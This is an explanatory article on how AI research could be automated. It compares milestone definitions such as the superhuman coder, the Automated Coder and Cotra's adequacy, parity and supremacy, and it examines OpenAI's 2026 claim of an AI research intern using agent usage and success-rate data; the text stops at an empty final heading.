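# Milestones for automating AI research, from the superhuman coder to the fully automated AI researcher

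## What does AI research consist of, and what would it mean to automate it?

AI research is the work of making AI models better. A model is a very large collection of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers, using a vast supply of examples, until the model predicts text or solves problems well. Researchers look for ways to train a better model, or an equally good one for less money. At the companies that build the largest models, this work includes much that a university would call engineering, such as writing software that spreads one calculation over thousands of chips, cleaning datasets, and monitoring training runs for days in case something goes wrong. Many writers call all of this work "AI R&D", for research and development.

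Automating AI research means handing some or all of this work to AI systems. Unlike most jobs, AI research produces the systems that would be doing it, so better models could speed up the search for further improvements. The size of this effect depends on which parts of the job the models take over.

### One improvement, from idea to training run

Language models use a mechanism called attention, which compares each word in a passage with the other words. Doubling the length of the passage roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, and sparse attention skips most of them. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers about a sample task, which was to replace the attention in an existing model with sparse attention, train the model a little further, and measure the result. One researcher had once spent at least a month on variants of the idea.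 Another thought automating the task would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

Writing code is only one step in an AI research project. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, proposes sorting the work into six phases and more than sixty tasks in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies this scheme to the company's own staff and lists the phases as decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

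For sparse attention, researchers first have to decide that handling long passages is worth the people and chips, which could instead go to better training data. They may also decide to end a project that began last month. In the design phase, they turn the idea of skipping most comparisons into something they can test. They choose which comparisons to keep and work out how small the trial model can be while still producing results that apply to a large one. The build phase covers code and datasets, which here include new low-level software for the chips, a collection of long documents, and a test of whether the model can still find a fact from two hundred pages earlier.

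Running the experiment can be as simple as starting the program. Large experiments are harder to run, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). Researchers distribute the work over many machines, watch for signs of failure and step in as problems arise, relying on rules of thumb. Epoch AI's description of this phase also includes maintaining the chips and keeping finished models available to users.

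If the sparse model does slightly worse than the ordinary one, the idea may be bad or the code may have a bug. One of Owen's interviewees raised the same problem about delegating experiments to AI. When the system reports a failure, the researcher has to work out whether the method doesn't work or the system made a mistake. Results from small models can also mislead. Another interviewee pointed to training methods that had never worked on small models but worked on very large ones. Analysis therefore takes a good deal of judgment about which results to believe.

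The team then shares its findings, and colleagues critique them. The next decision is whether to drop the idea, vary it, or try it at a larger scale. An idea that survives enough of these rounds goes into a core training run, the expensive run that produces the company's next main model.

People debating automation tend to reduce this map to two terms, "coding" and "research taste." Coding covers most of the build phase, plus the scripts and debugging needed in the run and analyze phases. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. Researchers use it in the decide phase, when developing ideas in the design phase, and when interpreting results in the analyze phase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly separates engineering from research, but it also counts infrastructure and the oversight of training as engineering.

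Some work fits neither term well, such as keeping a cluster of chips working or explaining a result to the team that has to act on it. Some tasks that look technical also involve taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a promising training recipe. Epoch AI tried to divide tasks that involve taste into smaller ones, because people disagree about taste.

Owen's interviewees described forming hypotheses as quick and implementation and debugging as slow, and they considered both kinds of work vital. The interviews date from 2024, before coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct code by themselves) were widely used, so they describe the job when people did nearly all of it.

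### What the work uses up

A research project draws on human labor, AI labor, data and compute (processing power). Experiment compute is the share of compute a company can use for trials like the one above. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, distinguishes it from training compute, which is used to train the main model. AI labor also uses compute, so a company that runs more AI researchers may have less left for their experiments.

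A project can have plenty of one input and still be held up by a shortage of another. Suppose a team uses AI to code forty variants of sparse attention in a week but has only enough chips for five runs. Coding another variant would add almost nothing, while choosing the five runs better would help a lot, so good taste saves compute. Another team might have idle chips because nobody can find a bug, and a third might have working code and free chips but too few long documents to train on.

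Economists describe such cases by asking how well one input can replace another. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives the example that left and right shoes are complements, because more left shoes are no use without right ones, while butter and margarine are substitutes. Kwa treats it as unknown whether coding and the rest of a researcher's job are more like the shoes or more like butter and margarine, and a good part of the argument about automated research depends on the answer.

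### Helping with a task, doing it, and choosing it

"Automated" can mean many things short of replacing all human researchers. Epoch AI rates each task in its list on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Rating | What the AI contributes | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | All of the work |
| 1 | An occasional lookup, idea or polished paragraph | Works much as before |
| 2 | Real speed-ups or improvements on parts of the task | Drives, and reviews everything |
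| 3 | Large chunks, under close direction | Makes the calls and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course, approves |
| 5 | The whole task, end to end | Little or nothing |

At level 2, an AI occasionally suggests a function or fixes a bug while a researcher writes the sparse-attention code. At level 4, the researcher asks the AI to compare three variants and checks the results later. At level 5, the AI runs the comparison without human supervision.

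The ratings apply to single tasks, though, and a system could earn a 5 for writing test code while people still decided what to test. Anthropic illustrates the difference by describing how its employees gain responsibility. A newcomer fixes a broken export button on request. Someone with more experience gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. A system that does well-defined tasks under direction, even if it needs no help with any of them, is therefore still some way from running a research program.

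Full automation would seem to require a score of 5 in every row of the list, including deciding. But Epoch AI notes that AI systems may not need to write each other summary memos, so a few tasks could disappear without anyone automating them, and that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like present-day research. New tasks could also appear. Chan and colleagues expect that people may shift toward verifying that the AI designed and ran its experiments correctly. Epoch AI also calls its scoring "quite subjective".

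### Time horizon and uplift

A common measure in this field is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed human experts on a collection of tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, they then fit a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon. Task length always refers to the time a human needs, though the AI may take only a few minutes.

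For example, suppose a model completes half of the tasks that take an expert four hours, and its odds of success double each time the task length halves. It will then complete two-thirds of the two-hour tasks and 80% of the one-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is therefore four hours, and its 80% horizon is one hour.

METR (2026), in a note on the limits of the measure, says that some work, where errors are serious or hard to spot, needs a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile. On the invented curve, the model reaches that rate only on tasks of about five minutes, so it cannot safely be given a three-hour job of this kind. Doubling the horizon does not double the amount of automation, since a model that fails less often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure then takes up more of a person's time. The tasks used in the measure are also software tasks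 with a clear result. Epoch AI contrasts them with coordinating five projects at once, over a million lines of code, with no clear sign of success or failure.

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies people's speed or output. If an analysis would take a researcher six hours alone and takes two with AI, the uplift is 3. An uplift figure means little unless we know whose work and which output it refers to. METR (2026), in a note on how AI changes the tasks people choose, distinguishes uplift on old tasks (the work people did before they had AI), uplift on new tasks (the work they do now) and uplift in value. Under simplifying assumptions, uplift in value lies between the other two.

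Kwa gives an example of why the gap can be wide. Staff at METR now build things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. If such a tool takes one hour to build with AI and would have taken twenty without, the uplift on that task is a factor of 20. But nobody would have spent twenty hours on it, so the gain in value is far smaller. People also judge their own uplift poorly. In an early-2025 METR study, participants overestimated AI's effect on their task times by 40 percentage points on average (cited in METR, 2026).

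### Three speeds that people confuse

In the same month, a company's code could grow four times as fast as before, its researchers could get twice as much done, and its models could improve only about 1.2 times as fast.

How much extra code raises researchers' total output depends on how much of their job is coding. Kwa's simplest model is a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics that raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, code output rises by a factor of M, and nothing else speeds up, their total output rises by a factor of M^β. For example, if they spent half their time coding and now produce four times as much code, their total output rises by a factor of √4, or 2. This assumes every new line is worth as much as an old one. If the AI uses twice as many lines to do the same thing, the real increase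 in code is only twofold, and total output rises by a factor of about 1.4.

Kwa calls this kind of uplift serial. It is as if each researcher did everything twice as fast. Doubling the number of researchers would be parallel uplift, which is generally worth less. Cotra describes a serial uplift of ten as a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring nine colleagues for each researcher would achieve less, because people who share a project duplicate work and wait for one another.

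Faster researchers still need compute to test their ideas. Kwa cites a rough rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the overall research speed-up equals (labor speed-up)^0.55 × (compute growth)^0.45. By this rule, if compute stays fixed, researchers who work twice as fast find better methods about 1.5 times as fast.

Better methods are only part of what improves a model. Companies also train each generation with more compute, and that growth does not speed up when researchers work faster. If methods and compute normally contribute equally, speeding up one of them 1.5-fold makes models improve a little over 1.2 times as fast. Cotra estimates that AI would have to speed up research labor somewhere between four and nine times to double the pace at which models improve. The exponents in these formulas are guesses with some evidence behind them. The order of the three speeds is much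 more certain than the numbers, and a report of faster coding does not by itself establish that models are improving faster.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. The pace would depend on how much each generation contributes to developing the next, and on how much time is spent waiting for chips, data and experimental results.

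## How are the superhuman coder and the milestones after it defined?

The best-known milestones for automating AI research come from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over first the coding and then the research, and soon become far more capable than any human. To forecast when each step might happen, the group defined the milestones in two technical supplements. It loosened several of the definitions in December 2025. Other people have since proposed thresholds that sound similar but test something different.

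### The superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines the first milestone, the superhuman coder. A company has a superhuman coder when it could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent completes coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

For example, a company with 100 research engineers would need to be able to run 3,000 agents. Each agent does as much coding work as 30 copies of the company's best engineer, so together they do as much as 90,000 copies. If the company owns 60,000 chips, the agents can use only 3,000 of them, one chip each, which leaves 57,000 for experiments, training and customers.

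Speed here means how long a task takes to finish. A job that takes the best engineer thirty hours has to take an agent one hour, whether the agent gets there by writing faster or by making fewer false starts. The agents also have to handle tasks from any researcher's specialty, so a system that excelled at cleaning data but couldn't write low-level chip code would not qualify.

The other supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), bases the required number of agents on the company's human researchers instead of its research engineers. If our company had 250 human researchers in total, the requirement would rise from 3,000 agents to 7,500. The difference probably matters little to the forecasts, since both numbers are enormous, but it means AI 2027 has two slightly different definitions of the superhuman coder.

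The definition of a superhuman coder covers implementing experiments, which includes running and monitoring them, but not selecting them. Kokotajlo and Lifland separate the two, much like the split between coding and research taste. A superhuman coder could write forty variants of sparse attention in a morning, but people would still choose which ones to run. In the scenario, elite human scientists direct large teams of agents in this way. The definition doesn't require research taste, but Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the first superhuman coder would have at least as much of it as the median researcher at a leading company. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that it would already be a complete AI researcher.

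No existing test measures all this directly, so Lifland and Jurkovic describe what a system with a top score on RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks, would still have to do to qualify as a superhuman coder. It would first have to complete month-long software projects 80% of the time, with clear instructions and ready-made tests, changing up to 10,000 lines of code. Next it would have to do the same inside codebases of more than half a million lines. After that it would have to work from a vague description without tests, then handle several interdependent projects, and then handle the exact projects that the leading companies pursue. It would also have to meet the requirements for cost and speed. The two forecasters disagreed about how long a time horizon the same definition implied on tasks like METR's. Lifland's median was ten years of human work, and Jurkovic's was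 six weeks.

### Superhuman and superintelligent researchers

The superhuman AI researcher must do the whole job of AI research, not just the coding. In the 2025 version, it does the work of the best human AI researcher 30 times as fast, in 30 times as many copies, and with enough variety to do the same for other top researchers who have different strengths. Unlike the superhuman coder, it must have research taste, at the level of the best human. Because coding is part of AI research, any system that meets this definition is also a superhuman coder.

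No human can serve as the standard for the next milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher, so Kokotajlo and Lifland define it using the gap in skill between the company's median researcher and its best one. The superintelligent researcher must be above the best researcher by twice that gap. They measure skill by the value of a researcher's labor, setting aside any shortage of compute, and they measure the gap in doublings. If the best researcher is worth eight times as much as the median one, the gap is three doublings, so the superintelligent researcher must be six doublings above the best, or 64 times as good. The requirements of 30 times the speed and 30 times the copies still apply.

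In general, if the best researcher is *r* times as good as the median, the superintelligent one is *r*² times as good as the best. The result is very sensitive to *r*, which nobody has measured well. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) puts the ratio for research taste at about 4, which gives a factor of 16. Greenblatt has guessed that the best employee is ten times as good as the median at using compute, which gives a factor of 100.

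The final milestone, artificial superintelligence, applies a similar rule to every cognitive task, so it is no longer about AI research in particular.

### The Automated Coder

In December 2025 the same group published a new forecasting model, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), with a different headline coding milestone, the Automated Coder. An AI system meets this milestone if a present-day AI company could replace all its human coders with the system and work as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI. The system may use up to 5% of the company's compute.

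According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The Automated Coder is a much lower bar than the superhuman coder. The company with 100 engineers would need AI that can match those engineers at their actual skill and normal speed, whereas a superhuman coder would have to match the equivalent of 90,000 copies of its best engineer. Lifland explained the difference in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The host, Daniel Filan, first thought a superhuman coder would need 30 times the numbers and 30 times the speed just to keep up with an ordinary workforce, which would make it the weaker milestone. Lifland corrected this by asking him to imagine copying every human coder 30 times and speeding up all the copies 30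 times. A company with a superhuman coder would be indifferent between that workforce and the AI.

Lifland said the comparison assumes that the staff work without AI and lose no time relearning how to do so. Filan had asked about this because engineers would be using AI for much of their work by the time any company faced such a choice. Lifland added that human coders would still be useful after the milestone. A company that would keep the AI if it had to choose would presumably prefer to keep both.

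An Automated Coder would also speed up coding enormously, even though it only has to match the human staff. To replace them, it must handle the tasks it is worst at, and by then it will be far better than people at most of the others. In the August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo estimates that people and AI together would by that point be coding about 20 times as fast as people alone. The group's full model gives a median of 32 times.

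The forecasters have said little about why they changed milestones. Lifland told AXRP only that there were "various reasons". The new model's structure suggests one. It treats AI's efficiency at turning compute into coding labor as a continuous quantity that keeps rising after the milestone, so a separate requirement for 900 times the labor of the human workforce would add little. The model's first stage ends when AI can do the coding by itself, and the Automated Coder marks that point.

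The wording can still mislead. The December post says that an Automated Coder "can fully automate" a project's coding, which sounds as though people would have nothing left to add. The version about layoffs leaves out the limit on compute. A company might well prefer its AI to its engineers even if the AI used a third of its chips, and that AI would pass the layoff version of the test but fail the version with the compute limit.

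### The revised researcher milestones

The 2025 revision also removed the factors of 30 from the later milestones. The AI Futures Project now describes a superhuman AI researcher as a system that fully automates AI research and makes all human researchers obsolete. Its research taste must be as good as that of a company whose researchers were all as skilled as its best one. It can use 1% of the company's compute for this, and it must also qualify as an Automated Coder using the usual 5%. The compute allowance for taste is smaller because people currently spend less labor on choosing experiments than on coding them.

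The standard for taste is stricter than the one for coding, because a superhuman AI researcher has to replace a staff made up entirely of top researchers, while an Automated Coder only has to replace the existing staff.

The superintelligent researcher is still defined by the same rule about gaps, but the gaps are now measured in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's abilities spread. Suppose the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, which about one researcher in 740 reaches. The superintelligent researcher then has to be another six above the best, or nine above the median. On a bell curve, about one person in nine billion billion is that good. No real workforce contains such a person, so the definition relies on imagining an unlimited number of researchers drawn from the same process that produced the actual ones, for example from parallel Earths.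 The old and new rules give the same answer if skill, measured in doublings, follows a bell curve.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra starts from a different thought experiment, in which the leading company fires all its technical staff. In her earlier definition, AI research is fully automated if the company's progress on relevant benchmarks then slows by less than 25%, a figure she called "pretty arbitrary". She later used her blog, Planned Obsolescence, to describe three thresholds that mark changes in the relation between people and machines.

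The first is adequacy, the point at which removing the people would no longer stop progress completely. Cotra compares this with farming, which has never reached adequacy. Farm machines still need people to run them, so the harvest would be zero without people. Removing the machines would probably also cut the harvest by well over 90%. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines are complements, so a large contribution from AI doesn't show that AI could do the work alone.

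Parity comes when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people. If an AI company would lose 80% of its progress without people and 60% without AI, its AI is adequate but has not reached parity. If it would lose 40% without people and 90% without AI, its AI is past parity, though people would still be doing a good deal and the AI would still not meet Cotra's older 25% test. The Automated Coder milestone is nearly the same as parity for coding alone, since it also depends on which loss would be worse.

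At supremacy, progress would go faster without any people. Cotra gives the example of chess, where letting a computer play unaided wins the most games per dollar. A human with a computer partner can still draw against another computer, but only by deferring to the partner on every move. Supremacy is well beyond the Automated Coder milestone, after which people still help.

Cotra thought that AI agents were probably not yet adequate for AI research. She expected that, left to themselves, they would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She was not sure of this, and she pointed out that the point when agents become adequate would be easy to miss, because no company would hand its research to a system that could barely do it. Parity would also be hard to observe, since it depends on two experiments that no company wants to run. Cotra also applies the three thresholds to the production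 of chips and everything else that AI needs, which is a separate and much more physical question.

### Ninety-nine percent automation

Kwa's February 2026 research note for METR, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, defines its milestone as the point at which AI can do 99% of the tasks in AI research. The model does not separate coding from research taste. Kwa regards early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding already involves, and leaves out whatever superhuman taste might add later.

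In the model, people work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so if AI can do a fraction *f* of the tasks, labor becomes more productive by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). This factor is 2 at 50% automation and 100 at 99%. Kwa guessed that *f* was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which implies a factor between 1.33 and 2. Kwa deliberately assumed that *f* never reaches 100%, to keep the forecast conservative. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, the curve for coding continues past 100%, so AI does all of the coding at some level of capability.

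A company could reach 99% automation in Kwa's model and still fail adequacy, the easiest of Cotra's tests. The formula multiplies the human contribution by the other inputs, so output falls to zero if the number of people does. It assumes that extra work on one task cannot make up for another that nobody does. The percentage also depends on how someone divides research into tasks, and choosing what the company should work on next might count as only one task among very many.

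### The definitions side by side

The definitions of these milestones use different comparisons, so the milestones do not form a single sequence. The separate definitions of OpenAI's research intern and automated researcher describe kinds of work and include no comparison.

| Milestone | What it compares | Cost and speed | Research taste | Do humans still contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (April 2025) | AI agents with 30 copies of each engineer, all as good as the best and 30 times as fast | Both count; at most 5% of compute | Not required | Yes, by choosing and interpreting experiments |
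| Automated Coder (December 2025) | AI alone with the present coding staff, working without AI | At most 5% of compute; speed counts only through total output | Not required | Yes, in research and still to some extent in coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher (April 2025) | AI agents with 30 copies of each researcher, all as good as the best and 30 times as fast | Both count, as for the superhuman coder | Equal to the best human | Little or nothing |
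| Superhuman AI researcher (December 2025) | AI with a staff whose researchers all have the best one's taste | 1% of compute for taste, 5% for coding; no 30-fold speed | Equal to the best human | No |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (both versions) | AI's lead over the best researcher with twice the best researcher's lead over the median | As for the superhuman AI researcher of the same date | Far above the best human | No |
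| Cotra's adequacy | Progress without people with no progress at all | Only through total progress | No separate test | Yes, and most progress may depend on them |
| Cotra's parity | The loss from removing AI with the loss from removing people | Only through total progress | No separate test | Yes, often a great deal |
| Cotra's earlier "full automation" | Progress without technical staff with progress with them; the loss must be under 25% | Only through total progress | No separate test | Yes, somewhat |
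| Cotra's supremacy | Progress without people with progress with them; it must be higher without | Both count, including the overhead of working with people | No separate test | No, they get in the way |
| 99% automation (February 2026) | Tasks that AI can do with all tasks in AI research | The model assumes AI is never the slow part | Pooled with other skills | Yes, on the last 1% |

An AI system that meets the definition in the second row could be said to have "automated coding" while still falling hundreds of times short of the definition in the first. The two versions of the superhuman AI researcher differ by a similar amount, so a claim about that milestone needs to give the date of the version it uses.

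### How much does an "AI researcher" have to do?

A dispute about the term "AI researcher" began soon after the AI 2027 scenario appeared. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), Newman argued that the forecast overlooked Amdahl's Law, a rule from computing that speeding up part of a process helps only until the rest becomes the obstacle. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, and AI hardly helps with ten of them, which make up 1% of the work. Research can then go at most 100 times as fast, however good AI is at the other 190. The scenario forecast that a superintelligent AI researcher would speed up progress 250-fold, so even small exceptions would matter.

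Newman had taken "AI researcher" to mean a person with that job title. Many other people also help improve models. They gather and filter data, hire specialists to write more of it, devise tests, and build simulated training environments. A health care model may need doctors to judge its answers. Newman thought that if the milestone left such work to humans, reaching it could not produce the speed-ups in the forecast.

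Greenblatt replied that the milestone leaves nothing important out. On this reading, each milestone depends on the AI's weakest relevant ability. A superhuman coder has to beat research engineers even at its weakest engineering task, and a superhuman AI researcher has to do every task that would otherwise delay research. Greenblatt first wrote that such a system must be better than humans at "basically everything except vision". A footnote softened this to being competitive with the best experts at nearly everything and better at the central parts of AI research.

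Newman was startled and called the name a very bad one for a system with such a wide range of skills. He also asked where the range ended, whether the system would have to be a superhuman novelist to improve a model's fiction, and, if so, why vision was exempt. Greenblatt answered that human researchers improve models' creative writing without being great writers. In this view, expertise outside software and machine learning almost never matters for building more capable AI, except perhaps for getting data from people.

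Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, largely confirmed the broad reading. *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* records him saying that the definition should cover everything researchers and engineers at these companies do to make AI better at AI research. He was inclined to leave out work they don't do themselves, chiefly data collection. He also admitted that he had not put much effort into the boundary, because he expected it to matter less than Newman thought. He considered research taste the key skill and thought it carries over fairly well from one subject to another. In the original discussion, an author also conceded that a superhuman AI researcher might be worse than humans at some activities, as long as they were few and it was not much worse.

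Newman then withdrew the claim that Amdahl's Law would limit progress after each milestone. If the AI can by definition do everything that would hold research up, no human task remains to slow it down, although a shortage of compute still could. But the broad definition also makes the milestone harder to reach, because the AI must first overcome the obstacles Newman had expected to come after it. He said he might now expect the milestone to take longer.

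The same is partly true of the superhuman coder. Lifland argued that months-long coding projects, like other research work, are often vague and produce few intermediate results that are easy to check. He therefore expected AI to master coding not long before the fuzzier skills. Newman took this to mean that even a superhuman coder would have to be close to a general human-level intelligence, although the name suggests a narrower skill.

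The December 2025 revision describes automating all AI research, but its formal test covers only coding and research taste. A system could pass this test at a company that still relied on people to commission data from doctors. Whether human researchers were then obsolete would depend on how often the other work had to wait for those people. Newman had asked for someone to write down everything that goes into making a better model. Epoch AI's list of more than sixty tasks, published the following year, makes it possible to check a claim of full automation task by task.

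## Has OpenAI built the research intern it promised, and what is due in 2028?

OpenAI first set a deadline for automated research in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team was to work on making AI systems do what people intend, a problem called alignment, when those systems are much smarter than the people who build them. It planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use a great deal of compute to run it on the rest of the problem. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by that date and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems, so the automated researcher would have had to arrive well before July 2027.

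The team lasted ten months, until Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other groups. When he left, Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI still argues that an automated researcher could work on alignment, but its later goals cover all of AI research, including work that makes models more capable.

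### The October 2025 livestream

On October 28, 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, presented two new dates on a livestream. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He described these goals as the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research program. In a post on X, he warned that the company might totally fail to meet them. He wanted to publish them anyway because the consequences could be so large, and he thought such dates were more useful than another definition of artificial general intelligence.

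According to *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*, an online account of the livestream, Pachocki said the intern would use very large amounts of compute to speed up researchers' work considerably. The 2028 system would complete large research projects independently. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* likewise describes the 2028 system as fully automated.

Pachocki also said that OpenAI's models had progressed from tasks of a few seconds to tasks of about five hours, and gave competition problems as the example. An intern that could handle three eight-hour days of work would need to complete tasks nearly five times as long, so task length would have to double a little more than twice in eleven months. Research tasks also rarely have a clear statement and a checkable answer, as competition problems do.

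OpenAI's livestream used the loose terms "intern-level" and "legitimate", which left the company plenty of room to decide later what counted. By March 2026, outside writers were describing a fairly independent system. S5 Labs' *OpenAI's Path to Autonomous AI Researchers* (2026) describes an intern that would take on specific research problems and work through them independently from start to finish. AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern*, which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes one that would run experiments autonomously and make small scientific discoveries, using hundreds of thousands of chips. These accounts are secondhand, so they are better evidence of what people expected than of what OpenAI had committed to.

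### The announcement of September 2026

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements." It defined a research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction," including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Three weeks later at DevDay, the company's conference for software developers, Altman said, "We now have an AI research intern" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*), without the qualification about measurements.

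OpenAI's evidence comes from records of how its research staff use coding agents, including Codex, its main one, rather than from a new product or benchmark score. Some records show how much the staff spend on agents, others show how busy people and agents are, and fewer show whether the agents finish the work.

### Spending

By mid-August, the median researcher (ranked by use of agents) was using more than $600 of inference a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Inference means running a finished model, and OpenAI charges outside customers for it by the amount of text the model reads and writes. The investor Tunguz gives the median for late March as $14, so it rose more than fortyfold in under five months. OpenAI's next report, in November, put the median for October at $2,400, and some of the heaviest users reached $23,000.

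These amounts show how quickly agents became part of the job, but it is hard to tell from them how much research the agents did. OpenAI values the usage at the prices its customers pay, and *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* (Mink) points out that these are not what the computation costs the company. The researchers don't pay the bill, so they have less reason than a customer to stop an agent that is producing little of value. The programmer Willison (2026) noticed a jump in late July and guessed that staff had just been given GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released to the public in early September. If the new model cost more per word, spending would have risen even with no change in the amount of work.

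A survey in the November report gives a better idea of how much users value the agents. OpenAI asked 101 people what share of their team's headcount they would give up in return for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40%. That is a large share, but well short of parity in Cotra's sense, where losing the AI would hurt more than losing all the people. The trade was hypothetical, though, and people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

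### Activity

Most news stories led with OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI added up the hours that agents ran across its research organization, divided by eight, and compared the result with the days people worked. Before June 2026, the agents' total was smaller than the human total. By October, agents were running for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day.

Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, argued that the figure doesn't show a tripling of research, because it counts running time and not discoveries, successful experiments or better models. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, took it as a sign of how much work researchers hand over, which doesn't mean that agents have replaced them. The figure may not represent three extra colleagues for each researcher either, since Tunguz pointed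 out that a single agent running 24 hours a day produces three eight-hour workdays.

Running time is an unreliable measure of work done. Eight hours spent failing to fix a bug count as a full workday, while a job that would take a person all day counts as only one twenty-fourth of a workday if an agent finishes it in twenty minutes. Without knowing how common each case is, nobody can tell whether 3.1 overstates or understates what the agents contributed. OpenAI later repeated the number in *The work now within reach*, an essay about what businesses can do with its products and why customers spend more on them. In the same essay, OpenAI added that people still set the research priorities.

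In the human side of the ratio, OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organization as a "researcher", including managers, support staff and the people who build infrastructure. This fits the broad meaning of AI research that includes engineering, but it makes the figures a poor guide to the smaller group who choose and design experiments.

OpenAI also found that its researchers were contributing code faster and that each person who runs experiments was running more of them. The number of experiments per person was higher in August 2026 than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex, but OpenAI acknowledges that its available compute also grew a lot over that period. A team with twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments of the same size without any help from AI. The count also gives equal weight to important and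 unnecessary experiments.

### Finished work

In an internal OpenAI channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help, the number of new posts per day fell during 2026. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went instead. Attendance also dropped at office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. These declines are more informative than a record of how long the agents ran, because the agents seem to have removed a need for human work. However, this work is troubleshooting, and an intern in OpenAI's sense has to do more than that.

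OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six phases of AI research. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August all the categories had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. That fraction could be small partly because OpenAI counted tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and a decision to cancel a project takes far fewer tokens than the software for running one. But OpenAI also says that people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

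Success rates come closest to testing the definition. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long a person would have needed for the tasks researchers gave to agents, and to look for evidence of whether the agents succeeded. From January to July, success rates generally rose for several task lengths. Agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on harder tasks. Over the last six months of the data, a human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours.

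In November OpenAI published a second report, *The jagged frontier*, with data on how often agents finished work without human intervention. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

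Even these ranges stop at a single working day, while OpenAI's definition of an intern includes tasks of a few days. When the length of the task doubled, the success rate fell from 46% to 35%. That cut the odds of success by a little over a third, from 0.85 successes per failure to 0.54. As a rough extrapolation, if each further doubling cut the odds by the same proportion, agents in October would have finished about 18% of tasks lasting two to four working days without help. The same calculation for March gives about 4%. These estimates rely on only two data points, and OpenAI's definition allows an intern to have help. Still, they are consistent with a system that can do some of these longer tasks but fails at most of them if left alone.

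The method has weaknesses. The classifier estimated task lengths, whereas METR timed human experts for its measure of time horizon. For the September report, OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and those probably include many of the vaguer ones, where an agent's judgment matters most. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI says the mix changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning what to delegate.

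Performance also varies with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. A human intern with this record would still be useful, but their manager would have to know which jobs not to assign them.

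### Did OpenAI pass its own test?

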